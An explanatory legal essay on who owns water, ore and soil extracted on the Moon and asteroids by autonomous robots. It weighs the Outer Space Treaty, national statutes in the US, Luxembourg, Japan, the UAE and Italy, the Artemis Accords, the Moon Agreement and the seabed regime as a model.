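# Who owns resources extracted by autonomous robotic missions in space

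## The treaty rules and the questions they leave open

Space resources are the non-living natural materials of outer space, such as water ice, metal ore, gas and the loose soil that covers the Moon. International law forbids states to claim the Moon, an asteroid or any other celestial body, but it has no agreed rule on who owns material extracted from one, and states take different positions. Machines will do almost all of the digging, and some will select what to take without human instruction, which makes an old problem of property law harder.

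The question has already come up in a contract. In 2020 NASA, the US space agency, offered to buy lunar soil from private companies. According to Fortune (2020), the winning bidder would pay for its own mission, collect up to 500 grams of material, photograph it, record the location and hand it over on the Moon. NASA would decide later how to retrieve it. NASA called the handover an "in-place" transfer, after which the soil would be the agency's sole property. It chose among the acceptable offers by starting with the cheapest.

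Suppose a robot on such a mission has scooped soil into a container and the photograph has reached Earth. The contract presupposes that the company owns the soil, since a seller can ordinarily transfer only what it already owns. The company must therefore have become the owner at some point between the first touch of the scoop and the transfer to NASA, but it is much less clear what made it the owner.

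Lawyers start from the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually known as the Outer Space Treaty. It binds nearly every state that can reach space. Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database entry, *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, shows that Latvia joined in May 2025 and Malaysia in October, bringing the total to 118.

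### Five articles, in the order a mission meets them

Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a space agency or a company carries them out. Companies' activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". In practice, a government has to license a company's robotic mining mission before launch, supervise it afterward, and answer to other governments if the mission breaks the treaty. The article does not define "appropriate" or say how close the supervision must be, and the supervision requirement is even less clear when the robot makes its own decisions.

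Article I governs where the robot may land. It makes outer space "free for exploration and use by all States without discrimination of any kind", with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". No state needs another's permission to land, and none may close off a region to others. But the article also requires that exploration and use be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and describes them as "the province of all mankind". A mining company will read "use" as including the right to extract resources and keep them, while a country with no space programme may read "benefit" as a promise of a share. Article I defines neither word and sets up no system for sharing.

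Article II covers the ground where a robot works. Celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", whether by "claim of sovereignty", "use or occupation", or "any other means". On Earth, a state could once gain unclaimed land by occupying and governing it for long enough. Article II rules this out on celestial bodies, so a state cannot make lunar ground its territory by planting a flag or even by keeping a base there for a century.

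Article VIII covers the robot itself. The state that has the robot on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object", and ownership of launched objects and their parts is "not affected by their presence in outer space". So the scoop and the container still belong to whoever owned them at launch. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”* points out that someone who comes across another country's dead rover on the Moon gains no right to it, whereas someone who recovers a wreck at sea can sometimes claim a reward or even the wreck itself.

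Article VIII only preserves existing ownership, though. It covers the robot, which had an owner when it left Earth, but does not give that owner title to the unowned soil the robot collects. Putting the soil in an owned container does not change this, because the soil is still neither a launched object nor a component part of one. A landing pad that a robot bakes out of lunar soil would be a harder case, since the article also covers objects "constructed on a celestial body" and does not specify where their material must come from.

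When a second robot arrives, Article IX requires states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". A state with reason to believe that its own planned activity, or that of its nationals, would cause "potentially harmful interference" with others must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears interference from someone else's planned activity may request consultation. Article IX names no referee and does not set out what happens if consultations fail. Dunstan (2016), in *Mining outer space may be cool but is it legal?*, asks whether a second party can mine an asteroid that another is already mining, and who decides whether that is interference.

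### Where agreement stops

States agree on the sovereignty rule about as widely as they agree on anything in international law. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit is part of Colombia. This orbit is the ring above the equator where a satellite matches the Earth's rotation and stays over one spot. The Dutch Treaty Database lists ten states that objected between January and November 2025, including the United States and Russia, which agreed on little else at the time. Nine of the ten cited Article II.

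The case for private ownership of the ground is no stronger. Article II refers only to *national* appropriation, and some have concluded that a private person may own a crater even though a state may not. Dunstan and The Space Review both reject this argument, with good reason. Under Article VI, a private mission is a national activity that needs a state's authorisation, so a company's claim to the ground would count as its state's claim. In practice, title also needs a court to protect it against other people, and a state whose courts protected a company's exclusive ownership of a crater would be exercising the authority over lunar ground that Article II denies it.

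The treaty's wording alone does not settle who owns lunar soil once it has been collected. The word "resource" does not appear in the treaty. Some lawyers argue that this omission leaves extraction unrestricted, because Article I permits use and Article II forbids only the appropriation of celestial bodies. Others argue that lunar soil is part of the Moon, so removing it is still appropriation by "other means".

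The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have already passed statutes that recognise private title to extracted material. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for civil space exploration, treat extraction as compatible with the treaty and had 77 signatories by October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Other states want common rules. The April 2026 transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (COPUOS, where states negotiate space law by consensus) records the disagreement. The US delegation said that the existing framework works and no further binding agreements are needed. Greece wanted the subcommittee to develop an international framework for space resources, and suggested the body that administers mining of the international seabed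 as one model.

### Owning the ground and owning what comes out of it

Most of the case for private title rests on a centuries-old legal distinction between real property, which is land and whatever is fixed to it, and personal property, which is movable. Someone who buys a basket of apples owns the apples but has no claim to the orchard. Similarly, ore in the ground is part of the land, but once a machine has extracted it, it can become personal property with its own owner.

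Dunstan defends the American statute on this ground, arguing that it recognises rights in what a company has extracted but grants no interest in any celestial body. Dunstan's main evidence is the Apollo programme, which brought back 842 pounds (382 kilograms) of lunar material. NASA controls the samples strictly and has traded some with the Soviet Union, whose robotic Luna missions returned roughly 300 grams in all. The US government has also prosecuted people it believed had obtained lunar samples. It has acted as the samples' owner without claiming the ground they came from. The precedent is real but rather narrow, because NASA releases the samples for research, education and display, and a state may tolerate another's scientific collection without accepting that a company can sell ice by the tonne.

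The usual comparison is with fishing. No state owns the high seas, but a crew owns its catch. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, notes that the UN convention on the law of the sea does not expressly forbid anyone to claim fish still in the water. The prohibition follows from the freedom to fish, which would mean nothing if one fleet could own the uncaught fish. The same reasoning applies to lunar ice. If a company could own a deposit before digging it up, everyone else's freedom of use under Article I would mean nothing there. Su argues that the ban on appropriation does not extend to exploiting such resources, and that future rules should prohibit property claims over resources still in place.

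The Space Review identifies two weaknesses in the comparison, though it expects the idea of private title to prevail anyway. First, fish can replenish themselves, at least in a well-managed fishery, whereas a deposit of ice that one company has emptied is gone for everyone. Second, some legal systems class a usufruct, the right to take the produce of land that belongs to someone else, as an interest in the land itself. The Space Review gives the example of Louisiana, whose mineral code would probably treat the American statute's bundle of rights (to possess, own, transport, use and sell) as a burden on land. If so, a licence to extract already includes a small part of the real property that Article II rules out.

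A third weakness is that a drill, unlike a trawler, has to stay in one place, perhaps for years, and nobody else can drill the same hole. Investors will want some assurance about the site before any ore comes up. *Property Rights to Celestial Resources*, from the British Columbia branch of the Canadian Bar Association (CBABC), predicts that companies will press their governments for this assurance once mining is profitable, and that states may then move towards recognising rights to resources still in the ground. The distinction between the ground and the resources taken from it is therefore much less clear during extraction than afterwards.

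### How far the machine acts alone

In the old cases about fish and apples, a person holds the net or the basket. In space, the operator (the person, company or agency that sends the machine and on whose behalf it works) will usually be on Earth, and how much the operator decides can vary widely.

Under remote control, a person directs each act, such as moving the arm or closing the scoop, while watching a camera feed. Under supervised autonomy, a person approves the plan and the machine carries it out. The operator might mark a patch of ground and order ten scoops, leaving the software to work out the path, the angle and how to handle a stone in the way. Under full autonomy, the machine chooses what to take and when. It might survey a crater, rank the deposits, start on the richest one and move on when the yield drops, and the operator would learn of this from a report. One mission can use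 all three modes in a day. For example, it might drive itself to a site and then wait for a person to approve the first cut.

The farther a mission is from Earth, the more independently it tends to operate, because radio signals can travel no faster than light. A command takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, and the picture showing its effect takes another 1.3 seconds to come back. A patient person can steer a digger with that delay. For Mars, the one-way delay ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A signal can take more than half an hour to reach Psyche, a more distant, metal-rich asteroid that a NASA spacecraft is due to begin mapping in 2029.

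Signal delay slows any task that needs repeated correction. If digging a trench takes a hundred adjustments, each made after seeing the result of the last, the delay adds a little over four minutes on the Moon, but nearly three days where signals take 20 minutes each way. At that distance, an operator's response to a jamming drill would arrive 40 minutes after the trouble began. The operator must either allow the machine to stop, back out and try elsewhere on its own, or accept very slow work and some broken drills.

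The Outer Space Treaty does not distinguish between these ways of working. It places duties on states, and those duties cover "activities" and "objects" whether a person or a program chose the rock. In property law, however, the rule of first possession gives an unowned thing to the first person who takes control of it and intends to keep it, and both conditions presuppose a person.

Whether an operator can sell NASA the material its robot scoops up therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone may take the material, since the same treaty provides for free use and forbids appropriation. The second is whether, if they may, title goes to whoever extracted it, to humanity as a whole, or to nobody until states agree on rules. The third is whether a machine's taking counts as its operator's if the operator was on another world and had never seen the rock. Answering one question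 does not settle the others. A state can accept that extraction is lawful but deny that the extractor owns the result, and a court could accept private title in principle but find that the robot's owner never took possession of anything.

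## The view that whoever extracts a resource owns it

In November 2015, President Obama signed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which made the United States the first country to legislate for private ownership of extracted space resources. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019, Japan in 2021 and Italy, more tentatively, in 2025. All five governments accept that no state can own the ground of the Moon, but they treat extraction by a company as lawful. Four of them also provide, in different words, for the company to own what it has extracted, and none waited for a new treaty. The laws vary considerably in how much they grant, and the American one, usually cited first, may grant less than its supporters suppose.

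### The American statute, clause by clause

Congress put the rule in a long act that deals mostly with rocket launches, insurance and satellite photography. The International Institute of Space Law (IISL), in *Recent National Space Lawmaking in the USA* (2015), said the act addressed space resources only "in a preliminary fashion". The operative text fits on a single page and consists of three sections, 51301 to 51303, which make up the U.S. Code's chapter *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023).

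Only a "United States citizen" gains rights under the chapter. Congress took the definition from the rules on launch licences, where it covers individual Americans, any company organised under American law, and a foreign company in which Americans hold the controlling interest. A Luxembourg company with an American majority owner could therefore count as a US citizen for this purpose while holding a Luxembourg licence. The citizen must also be "engaged in commercial recovery", so a university that collects samples purely for study gains no rights under the act.

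The chapter defines a space resource as "an abiotic resource in situ in outer space" and expressly includes water and minerals. Abiotic means non-living, so this law would give a company no title to microbes that its drill brought up. An asteroid resource is a space resource found on or within a single asteroid. The separate term seems to be left over from a 2014 bill that dealt only with asteroids, since the act gives the same rights over both.

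The act defines a space resource as one "in situ", meaning still in place, but it grants rights in a resource "obtained", which is no longer in place. Read literally, the definition would stop covering ice once a drill lifted it, just when the owner's rights should begin. A court would presumably read the definition as describing where the material came from. A more serious problem, raised in The Space Review, is that land is also a non-living resource, so the definition could cover the ground itself. Digging in a crater does not amount to "obtaining" it, and the rest of the act suggests that land is not covered, but Congress could easily have excluded land by name.

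Section 51303 entitles a citizen engaged in commercial recovery to any resource obtained, including the right "to possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. Those rights cover almost everything an owner can do with movable property, so a company could burn its ice as rocket fuel or sell it to refuel another company's ship. The chapter omits most of what mining laws on Earth usually contain, such as royalties, time limits, a register of claims and a maximum area.

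The rights hold "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States", and this condition could apply to either of two parts of the sentence. If it applies to the list of verbs, a company owns whatever it has extracted but must use and sell it lawfully. If it applies to the word "obtained", the company owns only what it extracted lawfully, and a court that found the extraction contrary to the Outer Space Treaty would have to conclude that the company never had title. American courts normally apply a federal statute when it conflicts with an older treaty, but Congress gave up that advantage by writing the country's treaty obligations into the statute. Even before an American judge, a company's title may therefore depend on whether the treaty's ban on national appropriation covers extracted material.

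In section 403 of the act (Congressional Record, 2015), Congress declares that the United States does not, by passing the law, assert sovereignty, exclusive rights or jurisdiction over any celestial body, or ownership of one. This disclaimer is a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and is not binding. It is still decent evidence of what Congress meant, and a court could rely on it to reject a company's claim to a crater or an unmined seam. It is a weaker response to a foreign government's complaint, because a state cannot avoid its treaty obligations merely by denying that it has breached them.

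### Title to what a company has "obtained"

Section 51303 covers resources that a company has already obtained, but the chapter does not expressly authorise the company to obtain them. Durrani (2019), in *Interpreting “Space Resources Obtained”*, argues that the right to own extracted resources need not include the right to extract them, though most readers have assumed that it does. Durrani distinguishes two readings. On the "extraction" reading, the law authorises Americans to mine and makes them the owners of what they extract. On the "already-obtained" reading, it settles only who owns the material after extraction, and leaves to some later law who may extract, where and on what terms. Similarly, a law providing that anglers own the fish they have caught would not give them permission to fish in any river.

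Durrani cites as evidence the past tense of "obtained" and the history of the text. The act descends from a 2014 bill, the ASTEROIDS Act. Under that bill, if American miners had rival claims, an assertion of superior right would prevail if it was first in time, had a reasonable basis and complied with the United States' international obligations. Congress dropped that rule, possibly to avoid a dispute about how anyone acquires a right to a deposit. In a letter supporting the new bill, Henry Hertzfeld and three other specialists pointed out that the words "resources obtained" left the technical details for later, when officials would know enough to define them.

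Durrani also fairly presents the evidence on the other side. Section 51302 directs the President to promote the right of US citizens to engage in commercial recovery, which implies that the right exists. Bill Posey, the Florida congressman who co-sponsored the resource provisions, told the House that a company would gain ownership only by physically recovering a resource. He also read the Outer Space Treaty as allowing private parties to remove and use what they find. The House science committee took the same view in its report, and Durrani acknowledges that most academics, the State Department and the industry do too.

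Durrani finds the record inconclusive and decides the question on policy grounds. Where possible, American courts interpret statutes so that they do not conflict with treaties. In Durrani's view, the Outer Space Treaty does not clearly permit the extraction reading, and its underlying policy is to keep imperial land-taking out of space. A state that grants rights to mine the Moon comes close to claiming sovereignty there, so Durrani prefers the narrower reading, which leaves states room to agree on extraction terms later.

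This reading is not very persuasive as an account of what the bill's sponsors wanted, since they openly wanted American companies to mine. It is much stronger as an account of what Congress enacted. The clause that mentions the right to recover resources also makes that right "subject to authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government". Congress then gave the President 180 days to report on which authorities the government would need for that purpose, which suggests that Congress did not believe it had just authorised mining. The best reading probably lies between Durrani's two. Congress assumed that Americans may in principle mine in space, promised them title to what they recovered, and left permission for any particular mission to an agency that it did not name.

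### Who licenses an American mine

Eleven years later there is still no such agency. A company that wants to send a mining robot to the Moon needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio frequencies, and, if its cameras will photograph the Earth, a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. None of the three is responsible for approving the mining. The FAA came closest in August 2016, when, after consulting the State Department, it cleared a lunar mission on which Moon Express planned to test mining capabilities. It relied on the treaty's requirement of authorisation, but acted through its payload review, which checks what a rocket may carry.

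Congress knew about the gap when it passed the *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act*. In Section 108, it gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to identify suitable authorities for private activities in space and recommend an approach. OSTP (2016) replied by letter that April. Several Congresses and administrations have since failed to agree on a system for authorizing these activities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

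In August 2025 President Trump tried to get round the deadlock with Executive Order 14335, which instructed the Department of Commerce to propose a way of authorising missions that existing law does not clearly govern. The department's response, the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), came out in March 2026 and concedes that gaps in the present system make it unclear whether or how the government could best authorise and supervise every aspect of a novel mission. A September briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026), lists lunar operations among the activities that may fall outside any single agency's mandate, and notes that this also bears on the country's duties under Article VI.

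The certificate is the nearest thing the United States now has to a mining licence. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, it would cover lunar surface operations and the extraction of space resources, and the Office of Space Commerce would consult other agencies and issue a single document. Applying is voluntary. According to the office's web page *Space Commerce Certification*, in November 2026 it made an initial selection of four companies for a pilot phase and began evaluating their mission concepts. It has also released the first version of its application form for public comment.

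The scheme's legal basis is also weak. The office relies on section 50702 of title 51, to which Congress added a list of duties in the same 2015 act. The duties are to foster the industry's growth, coordinate policy, represent the department and promote American technology, and they fall well short of a power to license mines. Freeman, in *Cleared for Launch*, a commentary from the law firm Adams and Reese, doubts that the scheme follows the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Freeman adds that the companies that benefit from the scheme are unlikely to object.

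An American company in December 2026 therefore has a statutory promise of title, but no agency has a clear power to approve the digging. Lawyers disagree about whether the lack of an approving agency stops the company. Durrani cites Laura Montgomery's argument that Article VI has no direct effect in American law until Congress passes a law to implement it, so regulators may not block a mission based on the treaty alone. If that is right, the company could go ahead, but the statute ties the company's title to the international obligations of the United States, which include authorising missions like this one.

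### Luxembourg's single law

Luxembourg covered ownership and licensing in the same law. In February 2016, its government announced that it wanted to make the country a European centre for the space resources industry, according to the reasons attached to the bill (Chambre des Députés, 2017). An amended version took effect in August 2017, after objections from the Council of State, which reviews bills. The Space Review's *Luxembourg’s law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* describes the delay.

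Article 1 of the Luxembourg Space Agency's English text, *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), reads "Space resources are capable of being owned." The French original uses the word *appropriation*, which the French text of the Outer Space Treaty also uses for what states may not do, and some translators write "capable of being appropriated".

Under Article 1, a Luxembourg court can no longer reject a claim to lunar ice on the ground that lunar ice cannot be owned. The law does not define space resources, although Article 2 excludes satellite communications, orbital positions and radio frequencies. It also does not name an owner or fix the moment when ownership begins, so whether a particular company owns a particular tank of ice depends on the ordinary rules for acquiring movable things that have no owner. Possession matters a great deal in those rules.

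Article 1 also does not distinguish between ice in a tank and ice in the ground. The Luxembourg government probably did not mean to include ice still in the ground. Its announcement, *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017), promised that private operators could be confident about their rights over the resources "they extract".

In Luxembourg, anyone who wants to explore for or use space resources needs written authorisation from the ministers responsible for the economy and for space. For a commercial mission, the applicant must be a Luxembourg public limited company, partnership limited by shares or private limited company, or a European Company with its registered office in Luxembourg. It must also show that its central administration and accounting are in Luxembourg. It may not apply on behalf of someone else or transfer the authorisation.

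Most of what the ministers examine concerns people and money, much as in an application for a banking licence. The company must name every shareholder with at least 10 per cent of the capital or the votes, or its twenty largest if nobody holds that much. The ministers consider these shareholders' reputation, financial soundness and any reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing, and must reject the application if the shareholders are unsuitable. At least two people must run the company, and they need senior experience in the space industry or a related one.

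The technical requirements are shorter. The applicant submits a mission programme and a risk assessment, and shows that it can cover the risks from its own funds or through an insurer or bank outside its corporate group. It also needs "control and security arrangements for its technical systems and applications", which is the law's closest reference to robots. The law does not limit how large a site a company may work or for how long, but the ministers can set limits in an individual authorisation.

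A licensed operator must comply with the terms of its authorisation and Luxembourg's international obligations, have its accounts audited externally, and tell the ministers in advance about any change of managers. The ministers supervise the mission continuously, as Article VI of the treaty requires. The operator is "fully responsible" for any damage the mission causes, including during preparations. The application fee ranges from €5,000 to €500,000, depending on the complexity of the case. A company that still has to build its spacecraft has little time, because it loses its authorisation if it does not use it within 36 months.

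Under Luxembourg's 2017 law, exploring for or mining space resources without authorisation carries a prison term of eight days to five years, a fine of €5,000 to €1.25 million, or both. For lesser breaches, such as changing auditors without approval, the maximum is a year in prison and a €500,000 fine. A court can also order an unlawful operation to stop, with a penalty of up to €1 million a day for non-compliance. The law does not list forfeiture of the extracted resources among its penalties. General criminal law might let a court confiscate them, but nothing in the 2017 law makes title depend on having had a licence, so a company convicted of unlicensed mining could still argue from Article 1 that it owned what it extracted.

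### Japan, the Emirates and Italy

Japan's 2021 act makes ownership depend on the licence. A company submits a plan that sets out where, when and how it intends to work, and the Prime Minister rules on it together with the permit that Japan already requires for controlling a spacecraft. Under Article 5, which follows the old rule of first possession, the company comes to own what it mines in accordance with the plan by possessing it with the intention to own it. Article 5 does not cover resources mined outside the plan.

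The United Arab Emirates' 2019 space law, which the country replaced with a decree-law in 2023, required a permit to extract space resources. It left the Council of Ministers to set the conditions, including those for acquiring, buying, selling, transporting and storing the resources. The law did not explicitly make the extractor the owner, but its provision for licensed sales implied that someone could own the resources.

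Italy's Law 89 of June 2025 is the most cautious of the five. It requires authorisation for the exploration, extraction and use of natural resources in outer space, but has no clause on who owns them once extracted. If Durrani is right about the American act, it does nearly the opposite, granting title without licensing extraction.

| Law | Provision on ownership | Who approves extraction |
|---|---|---|
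| United States, 2015 | A US citizen has title to resources "obtained" | No agency with a clear mandate |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Space resources are "capable of being owned" | Ministers for the economy and for space |
| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Permit conditions cover acquisition and sale | The national space authorities, on the Council of Ministers' conditions |
| Japan, 2021 | The permit holder owns what it mines under its plan and possesses with intent to own | Prime Minister |
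| Italy, 2025 | None | Prime Minister or the minister for space policy |

None of the five laws distinguishes between material a person extracts and material a machine extracts. The legislators wrote about citizens, companies and operators, and seem to have assumed that an operator extracts whatever its equipment extracts.

### The Artemis Accords

In April 2020 President Trump issued Executive Order 13914, which declared that the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons". It directed the Secretary of State to seek joint statements and other arrangements with foreign governments on recovering and using space resources. It also directed the Secretary to object to any attempt to treat the 1979 Moon Agreement, which the United States never joined, as a statement of general international law.

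The Artemis Accords followed in October. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, NASA and the State Department drew them up with Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The eight founders include all five countries with laws on extraction.

Section 10 covers space resources. The signatories note that using these resources can benefit humankind by supporting safe and sustainable operations. They affirm that extraction does not "inherently" amount to the national appropriation that Article II forbids, and that contracts and similar arrangements about space resources should comply with the Outer Space Treaty. They commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction activities, and they intend to use their experience to help develop international rules, including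 in COPUOS.

The word "inherently" in Section 10 means that a signatory accepts that extraction can be lawful but remains free to say that a particular extraction is not, perhaps because of its scale or because it shuts others out. The section does not mention ownership. Its reference to contracts suggests that somebody will have something to sell, but a government could accept Section 10 and still believe that miners should pay into a common fund or apply to an international body for a site. Greece, one of the states asking COPUOS for common rules, signed in 2024.

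The Accords are also not a treaty. The signatories describe them as a political commitment, and under the closing provisions the text is not eligible for registration under the UN Charter's article on treaties. A state that ignored Section 10 would annoy its partners but would not break international law. The principles apply to the signatories' civil space agencies and to those acting on their behalf. They do not cover a company that mines on its own account unless its government imposes them through a licence.

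Even so, the number of signatories is growing quickly. It stood at 70 in July 2026, and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October, according to *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). Signing does not require a space programme, and many signatories have none. Among the major space powers, China and Russia have not signed. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that China plans its own international research station on the Moon in the 2030s, with Russia among 13 partner countries. Some signatories still work with China, whose two most recent lunar missions carried instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. But China and Russia (as heir to the Soviet Luna programme) are the only states that have brought lunar soil back to Earth by robot, so it is hard to treat the Accords as the settled practice of spacefaring nations while those two stay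 out.

### Why supporters think the extractor should own it

Supporters base their argument from the treaty itself on the word "use". Using lunar ice means drinking it, or splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen and burning them as fuel, and both consume the ice. If a company could extract ice but anyone else could then take it, the freedom to use it would be worth very little. The House science committee reasoned along these lines in 2015 when it found, in a passage Durrani quotes, that free exploration and use "includes the right to remove, take possession, and use" natural resources.

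American officials held this view long before an asteroid-mining industry existed. In November 1979, while the Senate was considering the Moon Agreement, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote a letter to Senator Frank Church that distinguished resources in place from resources that someone has removed.

The argument from use is a good one, but it does not fully justify section 51303, which also grants a right to sell. A research station could melt ice for its crew, and keep others away from the tank, without having any right to sell the ice. To justify sale, supporters must also argue that the companies that mine a resource will often not be the ones that use it. A company that is good at digging on the Moon may have no ship to refuel, and it will not dig unless it can sell. This claim about incentives is plausible, but it has little to do with what the treaty's drafters meant by "use".

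Supporters cite fishing on the high seas as a precedent. Luxembourg's legislators reasoned partly by analogy with the high seas, according to Mondaq's *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources*. A trawler there sails under the flag of one state, which licenses it and has to control what it does. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty sets up a similar arrangement, with the authorising state in place of the flag state. Other states have long accepted that the crew owns the fish without accepting any claim to the sea, which is good evidence that private title can exist without sovereignty. However, much high-seas fishing is now also subject to catch limits that governments negotiate in regional bodies, so the precedent is rather poor evidence that each state can set the terms of extraction alone.

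When these laws were being passed, companies and governments talked mostly about investors. A mining company has to spend money years before it has anything to sell, and its backers want to know that it will own any cargo that arrives. Chris Lewicki, who ran the asteroid-mining company Planetary Resources, wrote to the House leadership the day before the 2015 debate that the bill provided "a critically important element of legal certainty" and would help attract private funding. Moon Express wrote in similar terms. In his 2020 order, Trump blamed uncertainty about the right to recover resources for keeping some companies out of the return to the Moon. At a 2014 hearing, Posey had made the case in terms of competition, saying that if Congress did nothing, the business would go elsewhere, and that Russia and China would show the rest of the world little consideration.

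Donna Edwards of Maryland, who led for the Democrats in the House debate, supported the commercial space industry in general. But she complained that Congress was rushing into a policy on space mining without doing the work needed to make it consistent with the country's treaty obligations.

Later events give the investment argument only modest support. By March 2018, with the American and Luxembourg laws both in force, Planetary Resources had lost significant funding. Durrani notes that the reasons are unclear, and one company's troubles cannot show that legal title is useless. They do suggest that investors had other worries, such as whether anyone could mine an asteroid at a profit.

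Durrani also doubts that a national statute can give investors the certainty they want while other states dispute it. That depends largely on who the other party is. If an American company sells lunar ice to an American buyer and they have a dispute over it, an American court can apply section 51303, and that may be all the certainty they need. If another country's machine takes the company's stored ice, the statute will not help the company unless that country, or a court with power over the machine's operator, accepts that the company owned the ice.

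## The view that space resources belong to everyone

Many governments have never accepted that a company owns lunar ice simply because it dug it up. The opposing view is that the Moon and its resources already belong to humanity as a whole, so a company that mines them is using shared property and owes the other owners a say in the work and a share of the proceeds. People who hold this view seldom want to ban mining, or even private ownership. The most persuasive version of their position is that a miner can own what it extracts, but only on terms that everyone's representatives have agreed to.

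Lawyers call the principle the common heritage of mankind. It entered space law through the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually known as the Moon Agreement. The agreement's rules cover the Moon, asteroids and every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. They do not apply to material that reaches the Earth naturally, such as meteorites.

### Article 11, paragraph by paragraph

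Article 11 first declares that the Moon and its natural resources "are the common heritage of mankind". The same sentence adds that this principle is expressed in the rest of the Agreement, above all in paragraph 5, so the phrase has little content of its own. Paragraph 2 repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation.

Paragraph 3 bars any state, organisation, company or individual from owning the Moon's surface, its subsurface or "natural resources in place". This goes further than Article II of the older treaty, which does not expressly name private owners. Under the same paragraph, putting vehicles or equipment on the Moon creates no ownership of the ground, so an operator gains no right to a deposit by keeping a robot on it for ten years.

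In paragraph 5, the parties promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The Agreement does not appoint anyone to decide when that time has come. If a third of the parties request a review conference and a majority agree to hold it, the conference must consider the question.

Paragraph 7 lists the regime's main purposes: the orderly and safe development of the resources, their rational management, wider opportunities to use them, and "an equitable sharing" of the benefits among the parties. The shares need not be equal, because the regime must give special consideration to both developing countries and countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. A state that paid for the first prospecting missions could therefore fairly ask for more than one that paid for nothing.

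The Agreement does not expressly prohibit mining before the regime exists. Paragraph 8 only requires resource activities to be compatible with the regime's purposes and with the right to collect samples. A company from a member state could argue that it is free to start, provided it works safely and shares some of the benefits. A stricter reader would reply that nobody can share equitably until the parties have agreed what equitable sharing means.

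Article 6 allows states to collect minerals and other substances during scientific work. The samples "remain at the disposal" of the states that had them collected, though those states should consider giving some to other countries' scientists. States may also use lunar material "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions", so a research robot could make fuel for its trip home. The article would fit less well if a Dutch company collected 500 grams of soil and sold it to NASA, because a sale is not a scientific investigation, even when the buyer is a space agency.

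### Seventeen parties

The obvious objection is that few states have joined the Moon Agreement. The United Nations treaty record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. The United States, Russia, China and Japan are not parties, and France and India signed but never ratified. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, half a year after signing the Artemis Accords, and ceased to be a party on 5 January 2024.

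*The role of the Moon Agreement in the governance of lunar activities* (2024), by a study group of the International Institute of Space Law, offers the fullest reply. States negotiated the agreement for seven years, and the General Assembly adopted it unanimously, with the support of countries that later did not join. It remains the only treaty written specifically for activities on the Moon. Non-members also follow parts of it, since the United States, Russia and China have all shared lunar samples. The study group also presents the missing regime as a strength, because the drafters left later governments free to design one for the technology of their time.

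This shows that the Agreement is worth reading, but hardly that it binds states that have not joined it. Voting to adopt a text is not consent to be bound by it, and states were sharing samples before the Agreement existed. The study group also thinks work on the regime should start now, wonders why the parties have taken no steps, and questions the conduct of those that have joined separate initiatives. Australia, a party since 1986, helped draft the Artemis Accords.

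A second objection is based on the words "in place" in the Moon Agreement. If the Agreement forbids ownership only of resources that are still in place, it seems to permit ownership once someone has removed them. Secretary of State Vance drew much the same distinction in 1979. On this reading, the Agreement itself supports the American and Luxembourg laws.

The textual point is sound, but it only partly supports the miner's claim. Paragraph 1 declares the Moon's natural resources common heritage, without limiting this to resources in place, and paragraph 5 puts their exploitation under the future regime. So the best reading is that title can arise once a machine has extracted the ore, but the regime determines who may extract it and what they owe. States have already created a similar system for the ocean floor.

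### How the seabed regime works

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the minerals in it, the common heritage of mankind. The rights in those minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. A company that wants to look for nodules, the potato-sized lumps of metal on the deep ocean floor, needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority.

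The convention then works like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. The applicant surveys an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority picks one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise, and the company gets the other. The Authority also receives the survey data, so a country that could not afford to prospect can start with a deposit that someone else has found.

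The company pays a fee to apply. Once it mines commercially, it will also owe an annual charge and either a royalty or a royalty combined with a profit share, at rates in line with those for mining on land. The Authority must distribute the proceeds equitably. In return, the company gains title to the minerals when it recovers them under the convention's rules.

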